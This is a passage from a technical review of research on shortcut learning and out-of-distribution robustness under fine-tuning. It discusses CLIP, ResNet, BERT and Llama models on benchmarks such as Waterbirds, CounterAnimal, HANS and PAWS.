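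Nam and colleagues also repeated the measurement of feature movement in CLIP. Fine-tuning did not move the features further for ID images than for OOD images, and on DomainNet it moved them further for OOD images. LP-FT reduced the movement, as the theory predicts, but did not improve OOD accuracy. They propose instead that fine-tuning weakens the match between CLIP's image features and its text features. When they compared several fine-tuning methods, the models whose match with random text changed least kept the most OOD accuracy relative to ID accuracy. This is a correlation, but it fits the finding that the best starting head was the caption-based one, which is built from text features.

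Keeping the features nearly unchanged may not always help either. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports that methods designed to preserve pretrained weights, features or outputs do not improve OOD robustness for every model architecture.

Some of the CLIP evidence favors LP-FT. Kim and colleagues list results for the same CLIP model in which LP-FT averaged 60.3 percent on the five ImageNet variants, compared with 52.8 for ordinary fine-tuning and 58.4 for the zero-shot model. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that LP-FT preserved robustness to several visual factors. LP-FT had only a small effect in ImageNet-RIB, a later benchmark that fine-tunes models on one ImageNet variant and tests them on the others.

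How the head was trained in the first stage may explain part of the disagreement. Kumar and colleagues' probe for this CLIP model averaged 58.1 percent on the four variants that Nam and colleagues used, while Nam and colleagues' own probe averaged 54.4 percent, though the two probes were only about a point apart on ImageNet. The second stage then raised Kumar and colleagues' average by 2.5 points and lowered Nam and colleagues' by 1.1.

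## Known shortcuts in image models and whether robust features survive (from 2022)

In Trivedi and colleagues' test with digits, a fully fine-tuned network relied on the digit far more than a linear probe did. Fine-tuning may have destroyed the features used to recognise a bird, in which case only further training of the network can restore them. Alternatively, those features may have survived while the head gives more weight to the digit, in which case a new head would be enough. Ordinary accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, but a researcher who knows the shortcut can test the output and the features separately.

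### Refitting the head on balanced data

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a test that is also a remedy. For images, it starts with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. On Waterbirds it goes like this:

1. Fine-tune the whole network in the ordinary way. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird against the wrong background, so the background is a strong shortcut.
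2. Throw away the head and freeze the features.
3. Take a small set of images that the network did not train on, and drop images until all four combinations of bird and background are equally common. About 500 remain, and in these the background does not predict the bird.
4. Fit a new head to the frozen features of these images by logistic regression. ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, far more than there are images, so a penalty pushes many of the head's weights to exactly zero.
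5. Repeat with different random balanced subsets, ten times in all, and average the ten heads.

The team did the same with CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, where the task is to tell blond hair from other hair. Gender is the shortcut, because only 1 percent of the training images show blond men. The table gives accuracies in percent and also includes group DRO, which trains the whole network to do well on its worst group and requires a group label for every training image.

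| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned network, original head | 74.9 | 98.1 | 46.9 | 95.3 |
| Same features, new head | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.3 | 91.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 93.5 | 88.9 | 92.9 |

The first two rows use identical features, so the gains of 18 and 41 points come entirely from the head. The averages fall because they weight each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut is usually right. The same procedure improved BERT by 9 and 15 points on two text tasks.

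Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the features without training a new head. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 50, 95 or 100 percent of the time. Worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images was 91.9, 73.8 and 38.4 percent, respectively. When the same birds were placed on a plain grey background, it was 94.7, 93.7 and 94.0 percent. The network that had never seen a mismatched background therefore recognised birds about as well as the others once the background was removed.

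They found that a network's score for a whole image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If the two contributions add up in the head, a new head can shrink one without changing the other.

Training settings changed the models' outputs much more than their features. Across eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and other settings, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranged from 24.1 to 76.5 percent with the original head and from 88.0 to 93.1 percent with a refitted head. A single worst-group score for a fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence about what the model has learned to recognise.

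Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, looked for the mechanism in small two-layer networks. In one setup, the inputs were strings of +1s and −1s, and the product of ten entries, the core feature, determined the label. The product of four other entries matched the label most of the time and so served as the shortcut. During training the neurons split into two groups, one for each product. Refitting the head worked mainly by reducing the weights on the shortcut group. Under ordinary training, the shortcut neurons persisted even after the network had fully learned the core feature. However, these networks started from random weights rather than pretrained ones, and the task was cleaner than most because the core feature predicted the label perfectly.

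### Comparing the features before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may have damaged the features even if a new head scores well on them, because the pretrained features might have scored higher. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore fitted the same kind of balanced head to features at different stages. The figures are worst-group accuracies in percent.

| Features | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
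| Pretrained on ImageNet, not fine-tuned | 88.7 | 73.1 |
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| Trained on the task from random weights | 53.9 | 85.0 |

On both datasets, fine-tuning on data with a strong shortcut made the core feature easier to decode from the network. The fine-tuned Waterbirds network still scored only 74.9 percent with its own classification head, so its output followed the background even though its bird features were better than those from pretraining.

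The last row shows how much pretraining contributes. A training set of fewer than 5,000 images is too small for a model to learn to recognize birds from scratch, but CelebA's is large enough for it to learn most of the relevant features of hair.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to 78 models on each of these two datasets and 40 on each of two others, satellite images and chest X-rays. On Waterbirds, fine-tuning barely improved the features of most models. ResNet-50 went from 88.2 to 92.9 percent, but ConvNext Large, a bigger network pretrained on the 22,000-class version of ImageNet, only went from 94.0 to 94.3. Many of the Waterbirds species are classes in that larger ImageNet, so there was little left to learn. For this reason, Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the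 main test of feature learning. It's an equally poor test of whether fine-tuning preserves features, because the model hardly needs to change them. On the other three datasets, which are more informative, the refitted score rose after fine-tuning for every model.

They also measured how well a new head could predict the shortcut itself. On CelebA, gender became harder to predict during fine-tuning in many of the models. Waterbirds and the satellite images showed no consistent trend. A model can therefore rely more on a shortcut without its shortcut features getting stronger, as long as its head uses them.

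Better pretrained models had better core features after fine-tuning. On three of the four datasets, a model's worst-group accuracy with a refitted head rose linearly with its ordinary accuracy. The relationship was less consistent with the original heads. On Waterbirds, many models with their original heads had a worst-group accuracy of around 20 percent, whatever their average accuracy. Pretraining the same ResNet-50 with labels gave the best features, and three methods that pretrain without labels came close. Starting from random weights gave much worse features on Waterbirds and the satellite images.

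Methods designed to resist shortcuts also appear to work mostly by changing the head. In Izmailov and colleagues' runs on Waterbirds, group DRO reached 90.6 percent and ordinary fine-tuning reached 68.8 percent. With refitted heads, group DRO reached 90.0 percent and ordinary fine-tuning reached 91.1 percent.

### Where a new head is not enough

This remedy requires some images in which the shortcut fails, and labels that identify them. Reusing balanced images from the training set works less well, giving 90.2 percent on Waterbirds and 80.7 percent on CelebA. The network has already fitted the few training images in which the shortcut fails, so their features differ from those of new images. When Kirichenko and colleagues left these images out of fine-tuning and used them only to train the new head, the CelebA figure rose to 89.0 percent.

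A network can also fail to learn the core features. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from random weights on "domino" images. The top half of each image was a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half held the core feature, which was a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. When the top digit always matched the label in training, every network scored 0 percent on its worst group. A new head raised the score to 99 percent for 7s and 9s, but it could not recover the core feature with high accuracy for cars and trucks.

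The accuracy that the new head recovered probably owes little to the cars and trucks in the training data. A head fitted to the features of a network trained only on the 0s and 1s did about as well, telling cars from trucks 61.4 percent of the time. When 1 or 5 percent of the training images were exceptions to the shortcut, though, the refitted networks nearly matched a network trained without the shortcut. The failure seems to occur only when the shortcut is perfect and the core feature is much harder to learn. Because these networks had no pretraining, the failure shows training failing to add a feature rather than removing one.

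Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, found a case where training does make pretrained features worse. It depends on noise. If annotators mislabel some of the birds, even a perfect view of the bird does not fully predict the label, and the background may predict it better. Ye and colleagues analysed a two-layer linear network in which the label y equals the core feature plus noise with variance η²_core. During training, the shortcut equals y plus noise with variance η²_spu. Training error is lowest when the weight on the core feature is

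α = η²_spu / (η²_core + η²_spu)

and the shortcut gets the remaining 1 − α.

Suppose the core feature has variance 1, the core noise is 0.4 and the shortcut noise is 0.1. Then α is 0.2, and the network puts 80 percent of its weight on the shortcut. Suppose also that the network has only one feature, which mixes the two cues in these proportions. At test time the shortcut contains only noise, and a new head can only rescale the mixture. Scaling it up recovers more of the core feature but also amplifies the noise. The best scale gives a squared error of about 1.02, compared with 0.40 for a model that uses the core feature alone. With the noise levels swapped, α is 0.8 and the error after refitting is 0.124, close to the minimum of 0.100.

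Ye and colleagues proved that when the core feature has less noise than the shortcut, the error after refitting is at most (1 + η²_core/η²_spu) times the minimum. When the core feature has more noise, they proved a lower bound on the error that can be far above the minimum. They tested this on domino images with a network pretrained on ImageNet. Training improved the refitted accuracy when the core feature had less noise than the shortcut, but brought it below that of the pretrained features when the core feature had more.

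Ye and colleagues estimate that Waterbirds has no core noise and 5 percent shortcut noise, so it is a favourable case for refitting. Qiu and colleagues' networks, which had cleanly separated neurons, also had a noiseless core feature. The optimistic results may therefore not carry over to tasks with unreliable labels, such as medical diagnosis. Ye and colleagues' remedy learns some features without labels, freezes them, and trains the rest normally. It improved accuracy by up to 4.5 points when the noise was large.

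Reliance on texture is another partial exception. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classified images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another by shape 21.4 percent of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0 percent by refitting the network's head on images with scrambled textures. Training the whole network on such images gives 81.4 percent. The new head could use shape information already in the features but could not make the network depend mainly on shape.

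### The shortcuts CLIP already has

Fine-tuning can only erode robustness that the pretrained model has. ImageNet variants mostly expose the weaknesses of models trained on ImageNet, so CLIP's high scores on them don't establish that it relies on few shortcuts. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built the CounterAnimal set to look for the shortcuts that CLIP uses.

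Researchers collected photographs of animals from ImageNet's classes, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then tested one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on the 400 million captioned images in LAION-400M, and kept the 45 animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. The model recognised 97.6 percent of polar bears on snow and 70.9 percent on grass. It recognised 87.8 percent of vultures against the sky and 41.8 percent in trees.

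The table shows some of the other models they tested, in percent. The CLIP models are all zero-shot.

| Model | Training data | Common background | Uncommon background | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to select the images) | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
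| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B (filtered) | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |

Every CLIP model tested did worse on the uncommon backgrounds. Larger models and models trained on carefully filtered data had smaller drops, while more data of the same quality helped little. The ImageNet ViT-B/16 and OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 are about equally accurate on common backgrounds, but the ImageNet model lost 5 points less on the uncommon ones.

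Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to these shortcuts than CLIP models. The test favours that result because it contains only animals and backgrounds on which a CLIP model had made errors. A test built from an ImageNet model's errors would favour CLIP. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, using a set of misleading images that included 50 known artefacts of particular datasets. The two findings are compatible if each kind of model has mostly learned the shortcuts in its own training data. In that case, fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet could weaken some of its shortcuts while adding others.

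Agarwal and colleagues analyzed the errors on CounterAnimal and showed that some of the drop has nothing to do with backgrounds. They point out, for example, that flamingos appear in different poses in the two halves of the set. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also found that reliance on the background can't be the whole explanation. The gaps of around 10 and 6 points for two strong CLIP models hardly changed with OCCAM, a method that directs the classifier to the object.

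Other tests give strong evidence that CLIP uses context. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) searched a pretrained CLIP model for such cues and found that accuracy on baby pacifiers fell by 69.1 percent when there was no baby in the picture. When Agarwal and colleagues used an image editor to put objects into new settings, the background accounted for 15.6 percent of the errors of OpenAI's ViT-B/16, compared with 6.7 percent on CounterAnimal. Shrinking the object as well cut accuracy from 52.2 to 25.0 percent and raised the background's share of the errors to 33.9 percent. CLIP evidently relies on the background most when the object itself provides little visual information.

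Agarwal and colleagues compared 18 CLIP-type models and found that larger ones were generally more accurate, but that the background caused a similar share of errors in larger and smaller models. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that bigger models lose less accuracy, since when that share is similar, a model that makes fewer errors overall also makes fewer because of the background.

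On Waterbirds, too, zero-shot CLIP depends on the background for both kinds of bird. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* reports an 18-point accuracy gap between backgrounds for waterbirds and a smaller one for landbirds, which CLIP classifies with 99.1 percent accuracy on land and 90.5 percent on water.

### Reliance before and after fine-tuning

Few image studies measure reliance on a named shortcut both before and after fine-tuning. *Spuriosity Rankings* comes close. For 89 models, it calculated how far a model's accuracy on images without a known misleading cue exceeds what its accuracy on images with the cue predicts. This measure dropped when CLIP got a head trained on ImageNet. Only the head had changed, so the drop is consistent with the results on Waterbirds.

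Wang and colleagues tested whether training on captions protects CLIP during fine-tuning. Their dataset, ColoredCOCO, has nine classes of object on coloured backgrounds. In training, each class had its own colour 80 percent of the time, and in testing the colours were mismatched. They fine-tuned CLIP once in the ordinary way with a new head and once with its original objective of matching images to captions. The caption objective gave no meaningful extra robustness, even when the captions named the background colour. The experiment compares two ways of fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much robustness either one removed.

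*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) measured one part of a network before and after fine-tuning, using chest X-rays. These images often have text, such as a hospital label, stamped in a corner. A classifier can use that text as a shortcut if some hospitals have more patients with a disease than others. The network, a ViT-Base pretrained on ImageNet, has 144 attention heads, which determine which parts of the image the network combines and are unrelated to the classification head. One attention head, in layer 8, concentrated on a single spot far more than any other head did.

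For each of 200 X-rays, Muhumuza and Kalenzi divided this head's average attention to the top left corner by its average attention to the centre, where the lungs are. They counted the image as showing annotation-reading if the ratio was above 2. To test whether the text was responsible, they painted over it with a texture like the surrounding tissue. Attention to the lungs then rose 1.52-fold in the images that had shown annotation-reading and stayed the same in the others.

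| Network | Images with annotation-reading | Average corner-to-lung ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 61.5% | 35.6 |
| Last two layers fine-tuned | 61.0% | 34.8 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 62.5% | 29.2 |

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that fine-tuning does not remove the behaviour and may entrench it. The first claim fits their data, since 121 of the 123 affected images were still affected after full fine-tuning. The evidence for entrenchment is very weak. The rise from 61.5 to 62.5 percent is two images out of 200, and the average ratio went down. Fine-tuning only the last two layers can't change what a head in layer 8 attends to, because the image passes through layer 8 first. The small difference in that row must therefore come from something other than learning, and the change after full fine-tuning is hardly bigger.

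It's also unclear whether this attention affects the diagnosis. In a classifier already fine-tuned on X-rays, switching the head off changed the predicted label for 4.9 percent of the images where it attended to annotations and 5.2 percent of the others. Switching off two more suspicious heads as well raised these figures to 9.8 and 11.7 percent. Muhumuza and Kalenzi think other parts of the network carry the same information, but the classifier may instead make little use of the text. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Painting over the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes would be a more direct test.

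The network's pretraining on ImageNet included no X-rays, so the head was probably a general detector of sharp contrast that happened to respond to printed letters. Fine-tuning on 200 images provided little training signal to change that response, particularly if the text helped to predict the label. Muhumuza and Kalenzi propose fine-tuning on two equally large sets of X-rays, one with the text and one without it, to test whether the fine-tuning data determine if the head keeps responding to text.

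## Shortcut reliance in fine-tuned language models (from 2022)

Language researchers have measured how reliance on a known shortcut changes during fine-tuning more often than image researchers have, because HANS and PAWS gave them ready-made tests. Their main result is that language models rely less on word overlap the longer they are fine-tuned. This looks like the opposite of the result for CLIP, where image models lose effective robustness as fine-tuning goes on.

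### Word overlap after one epoch and after six

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, fine-tuned BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, and tested them after one epoch and again after six. The test examples were pairs of texts that share most of their words. In some pairs the overlap shortcut gives the right answer, and in the others it gives the wrong one. The difference between the two accuracies is the heuristic score, or HEUR:

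HEUR = accuracy where the shortcut is right − accuracy where the shortcut is wrong

A model that always follows the shortcut scores 100, and one that ignores it scores about zero. The table shows medians over six runs for models fine-tuned on MNLI and tested on the word-overlap part of HANS. Each cell gives the results after one epoch and after six, in that order. Accuracies are in percent.

| Model | MNLI (ID) | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong | HEUR |
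|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 83.8 → 84.5 | 97.3 → 62.0 | 3.6 → 43.5 | 93.7 → 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 84.9 → 85.8 | 91.1 → 82.6 | 27.6 → 68.0 | 63.5 → 14.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 85.9 → 87.1 | 99.4 → 98.0 | 9.7 → 76.8 | 89.7 → 21.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 87.8 → 89.3 | 99.8 → 99.6 | 81.4 → 92.4 | 18.4 → 4.2 |

(The paper prints 4.2 for RoBERTa-large, although the two accuracies beside it differ by 7.2.)

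MNLI accuracy rose by at most 1.5 points between the two tests. A developer who stopped after one epoch because accuracy had levelled off would have had a model that relied on the shortcut far more than one trained for longer.

HEUR can also fall without a model learning to tell the two kinds of pair apart, because random guessing scores zero. BERT-base came close to random guessing. After six epochs it had stopped answering "entailment" to nearly every pair, but the average of its two HANS accuracies was 52.8 percent, up from 50.5 percent after one epoch, so it had barely learned the distinction. BERT-large and RoBERTa-base did learn it, with the same average rising from 59.4 to 75.3 percent and from 54.6 to 87.4 percent, respectively.

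Paraphrase detection improved much less. After fine-tuning on the Quora question pairs, RoBERTa-large's HEUR on PAWS fell only from 76.0 to 70.9, and the model correctly classified 23.9 percent of the pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. ELECTRA-large did best: its HEUR fell from 74.5 to 51.7.

For reading comprehension, Bandel and colleagues had annotators reword 365 questions to share most of their words with a passage, and the model had to decide whether the passage contained an answer. ELECTRA-large relied on word overlap less than ELECTRA-base did. Longer training made little difference to this reliance, which went from 37.1 to 35.9 for ELECTRA-base and from 18.1 to 18.8 for ELECTRA-large. The larger model had relied on overlap more heavily halfway through the first epoch, so some of the improvement may have come before the first test.

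### Learning from a few hundred exceptions

It seems odd that more training on MNLI should weaken a model's reliance on the overlap rule, since the rule gives the right answer for almost all the MNLI pairs it applies to. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) had already proposed an explanation based on the exceptions in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They counted 727 pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it, compared with McCoy and colleagues' count of 261. These 727 pairs are about 0.2 percent of MNLI's 393,000 training pairs. Pretrained models can learn from these few examples, but take longer to learn them than the rest.

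To test this, the team removed the non-entailment pairs with the most word overlap. Once they had removed 6.4 percent of the training data this way, most pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not lower their scores. The models' HANS scores therefore depended on the exceptions to the overlap rule in the fine-tuning data, not on pretraining alone.

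Pretraining did enable models to use the exceptions. A randomly initialized BERT fine-tuned on all of MNLI scored 49.9 percent overall on HANS, about the same as the 50 percent expected from guessing. Pretrained BERT-base scored 62.5 percent, and RoBERTa-large, which was pretrained on ten times as much text, scored 77.1 percent.

The training curves show why more epochs help. Tu and colleagues tracked the non-entailment pairs with at least 80 percent overlap separately from the rest. The training loss on these pairs took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind rose until about the tenth epoch, while overall accuracy stopped rising around the fifth. Many studies stop training after three epochs. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) also fine-tunes BERT-base for three epochs to match earlier work, but notes that going beyond ten significantly improves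 its HANS results.

The same explanation applies to the weak results on PAWS. The Quora data contain only 247 pairs that have the same words but different meanings, and PAWS sentences are harder, averaging 20.7 words against 9.2 in HANS. When the team trained models directly on examples like those in each test, all of them quickly reached 100 percent on HANS but struggled to reach about 90 percent on PAWS, even with nearly 12,000 training pairs. When the 247 Quora pairs were the only exceptions in the training data, pretraining gave no clear benefit. The randomly initialised BERT scored 40.6 percent on PAWS, and the four pretrained models scored between 36.1 and 42.6 percent.

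Bandel and colleagues read the earlier paper as finding only marginal gains from larger models and longer training, and argue that for word overlap the gains are large and consistent. They also tested whether the ability to learn from rare examples already exists before fine-tuning. They took 3,000 sentences from new Wikipedia articles, ranked them by the probability that a set of GPT-2 models assigned them, and measured BERT's and RoBERTa's perplexity on the most and least probable fifths. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts words better. BERT-large's perplexity was 4 percent lower than BERT-base's on the probable sentences and 15 percent lower on the improbable ones. For RoBERTa, the differences were 8 and 33 percent.

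Larger models are thus better at unusual text before any fine-tuning, which fits the idea that they also learn better from unusual training pairs. This evidence is only suggestive. Both sizes of BERT already had a perplexity of about 2.5 on the probable sentences, so the larger one had little room to do better.

### What pretraining gave BERT

These results don't contradict CLIP's loss of robustness, because CLIP could give robust zero-shot answers before fine-tuning. BERT has no such answers for entailment, so Bandel and colleagues compared two fine-tuned models, the first of which had already learned the shortcut. BERT-large's fall from 63.5 to 14.6 shows that later epochs undid much of what the model learned in the first, but it can't show whether fine-tuning reduced any robustness the model had beforehand.

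Pretraining prepares BERT to learn the robust rule during fine-tuning, but doesn't make its behaviour robust on its own. To learn the rule, BERT needs fine-tuning data that includes examples where the shortcut fails.

Chat models can answer HANS questions without fine-tuning. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested several of them zero-shot. On the word-overlap pairs, GPT-4 was right 96.7 percent of the time when the shortcut gave the correct answer and 100 percent when it gave the wrong one. LLaMA2-Chat-70B scored 66.9 and 40.7 percent. Fine-tuning could therefore erode robustness in some chat models, but others have little to begin with.

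Yuan and colleagues also put three random MNLI examples with their answers into the prompt. LLaMA2-Chat-70B then scored 100 percent on pairs where the shortcut held and 3.6 percent on pairs where it failed, which means it called almost everything an entailment. GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 83.8 to 38.7 percent on the pairs where the shortcut failed. GPT-4 hardly changed, and the smallest LLaMA2 model improved. A few examples can thus make a model behave as if it followed the shortcut, even though its weights have not changed. Asking LLaMA2-Chat-70B to reason step by step, without examples, raised its score on the misleading pairs from 40.7 to 69.7 percent.

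Models newer and much larger than BERT still fail HANS after fine-tuning on little data. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on a small part of MNLI. It scored 92.0 percent on MNLI. On HANS it scored 99.9 percent where the shortcuts held and 39.2 percent where they failed. Qwen 2.5 7B's HANS scores were 99.2 and 45.1 percent. RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model, got 92.4 percent of the misleading pairs right after six epochs on all of MNLI, but that figure covers only the word-overlap part of HANS. The other two parts are harder even for GPT-4, so the models aren't directly comparable. But a small sample of MNLI also contains few exceptions to the shortcuts, which by Tu and colleagues' account would be enough to produce a large gap.

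### Telling the model which rule to learn

Gao and colleagues also built a small arithmetic task whose training data contain no exceptions. The model sees two numbers and has to produce a third. In every training example, the first number is the answer minus 2 and the second is the answer plus 2, so "add 2 to the first" and "subtract 2 from the second" both work. In the test pairs, the two rules give different answers. Given 17 and 5, for example, the first gives 19 and the second gives 3. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B followed the first rule 65.3 percent of the time and the second 34.7 percent.

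Their remedy is to state the right rule in words and build it into the training loss. Each example appears three times: as it is, with a sentence describing the right principle, and with a sentence describing the misleading one. If L₀, L₊ and L₋ are the losses on these three versions, training minimises

L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋)

where λ and γ set the strength of the two additions. The minus sign penalises the model for reaching the training answer when the prompt recommends the wrong principle. At test time the model sees neither sentence. This raised accuracy on the arithmetic task to between 96.3 and 100 percent, whichever rule the team chose as the right one.

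The gain on real language was modest. The added losses raised Llama's score on the misleading HANS pairs from 39.2 to 47.5 percent, compared with 42.3 percent when the team put the right principle into every training prompt. They also had the model diagnose patients from synthetic histories, some of which included an early suggestion of the diagnosis. The suggestion was correct in 70 percent of those training cases and always misleading at test. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model diagnosed 65.8 percent of cases correctly without a suggestion and 37.0 percent with a misleading one. With the added losses, the figures were 68.2 and 45.2 percent. A written rule can therefore partly make up for the missing exceptions, but the model still follows the shortcut much of the time.

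### Runs that differ only in the random seed

Medians also hide large differences between individual runs. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, which found that LP-FT makes BERT runs more alike, examined 100 BERT models fine-tuned in the ordinary way on MNLI for three epochs. The runs differed only in their random seed, which set the new head's starting weights and the order of the training examples.

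The team looked at the straight line in weight space between each pair of models and measured how far the MNLI loss rose along it. For two sets of weights θ₁ and θ₂ with loss L, the height of the barrier is

max over α of [ L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂) ]

They defined the distance between two models as the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between them, then grouped the models by distance. This produced two groups, with low barriers within each and higher ones between them.

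The 12 models in the smaller group averaged 83.9 percent on MNLI, against 84.4 for the larger group, so the two groups are hard to tell apart on this standard test. On the HANS pairs where word overlap is misleading, the smaller group averaged 9.6 percent and the larger group 30.1, both below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

The larger group had its own shortcut, the rule that a sentence entails any complete clause inside it. One part of HANS tests this rule, by which "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited" would entail "The student waited". Models that resisted the rule tended to belong to the word-overlap group. According to the team, they resist it because they treat a sentence as an unordered set of words and never pick out the clause. The two basins thus separate models that rely on shared words from models that use syntax but apply it too crudely.

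Most runs stayed in the basin they had entered early. The team checked this on the Quora paraphrase task by grouping 100 models at three stages of training. Word-overlap models near the boundary drifted towards the other group, while those near the centre moved further into their own. The team concludes that these models are not simply undertrained.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence that the groups exist. The runs lasted three epochs, but Tu and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on HANS rose until about the tenth epoch, so a longer run might still leave the basin. The two paraphrase groups also differed very little on PAWS, with F1 scores (a measure that combines missed and false detections) of 43.6 and 42.4 percent.

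Averaging two good text classifiers can produce a worse one if they lie in different basins. The average of a word-overlap model and a syntax model can land on the barrier between them, where MNLI accuracy is lower than either model's. The paper suggests that this may be why model soups have worked less well for text classifiers than for images. Averaging two word-overlap models was safe and lowered the loss on the misleading HANS pairs, but it did not consistently raise accuracy on them.

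A developer can check for this problem without knowing the shortcut, because barriers measured on the training loss alone also predicted HANS accuracy. The developer can therefore sort the runs into basins before averaging them, but still needs a test where the shortcut fails to choose the better basin.

Separate basins may be unusual among pretrained models. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer, showed no clear groups on MNLI. On a test of grammatical acceptability, only one of 48 BERT models was separate from the rest, and it performed best on new kinds of sentences.

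### Shortcuts planted in post-training data

Developers today mostly fine-tune models that already follow instructions, and they sometimes train on bad answers as well as good ones. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three fine-tuning methods on Llama instruct models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce a good answer. DPO (direct preference optimisation) and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) also use bad answers and train the model to favour the good ones.

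The team planted nine shortcuts, each in 10 or 90 percent of the training data. In some cases, the good answers all contained something irrelevant, such as a date, that the bad answers lacked. In others, the training data covered too narrow a range, such as only arithmetic problems with answers from 1 to 5. The team fine-tuned 162 models this way and tested them on a wider range of problems.

More contamination often lowered accuracy. The largest drop came in questions about a document when the good answer in the training data was always "no answer". On arithmetic, however, accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly as the shortcut became more common. DPO and KTO did better than supervised fine-tuning on arithmetic but worse on most of the document questions, where they scored about 30 to 34 percent and supervised fine-tuning scored about 40 to 48 percent.

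The choice of training method evidently matters, but no method was the most robust in every case. Some of these differences may have little to do with shortcuts, since Shuieh and colleagues measured accuracy on the task and did not check which cue each answer followed. A method that teaches arithmetic better would look more robust on the arithmetic tests. The change in accuracy between 10 and 90 percent contamination is better evidence of shortcut reliance, and it was often small.

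### Removing the weak directions of the update

In June 2026, Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, reported that they could take much of a shortcut out of a fine-tuned model without further training. Like MonoSoup, their method works on the fine-tuning update. For each weight matrix, singular value decomposition splits the update ΔW into a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

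Each part responds to one pattern v in the layer's input and adds one pattern u to its output, with a strength given by the singular value σ. Sun and Troitskii keep only the strongest few percent of the parts and add them back to the original weights.

They fine-tuned all the weights of the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 1B. The four tasks were MNLI, the Quora pairs, checking claims against evidence, and detecting toxic comments. In the toxicity task, the shortcut is the mention of groups such as religions or genders. On evaluation data balanced between groups, they measured the gap between accuracy where the shortcut helps and accuracy where it misleads.

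In all 12 combinations of model and task, removing the weaker directions narrowed this gap while lowering accuracy by less than 2 points. The gap shrank by between 23 percent (Gemma on MNLI) and 68 percent (the smallest Qwen model on toxic comments). The best results came from keeping 5 to 20 percent of the directions.

These are best-case figures, because the authors chose how much to keep by looking at the gap and the accuracy on the evaluation data. The deletion itself needs no group labels, but choosing the best cut-off in this way does. (The abstract speaks of a fivefold reduction on toxic comments, but 68 percent is about threefold.)

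Three controls, run on toxic comments, address simpler explanations:

- Keeping the weakest directions instead of the strongest made accuracy collapse faster than the gap shrank.
- Keeping a random selection gave results between the two, so it matters which directions remain, not only how many.
- Training with LoRA, which limits the number of directions from the start, did not give the same benefit. At low ranks the gap was sometimes smaller, but only because the model had learned the task less well.

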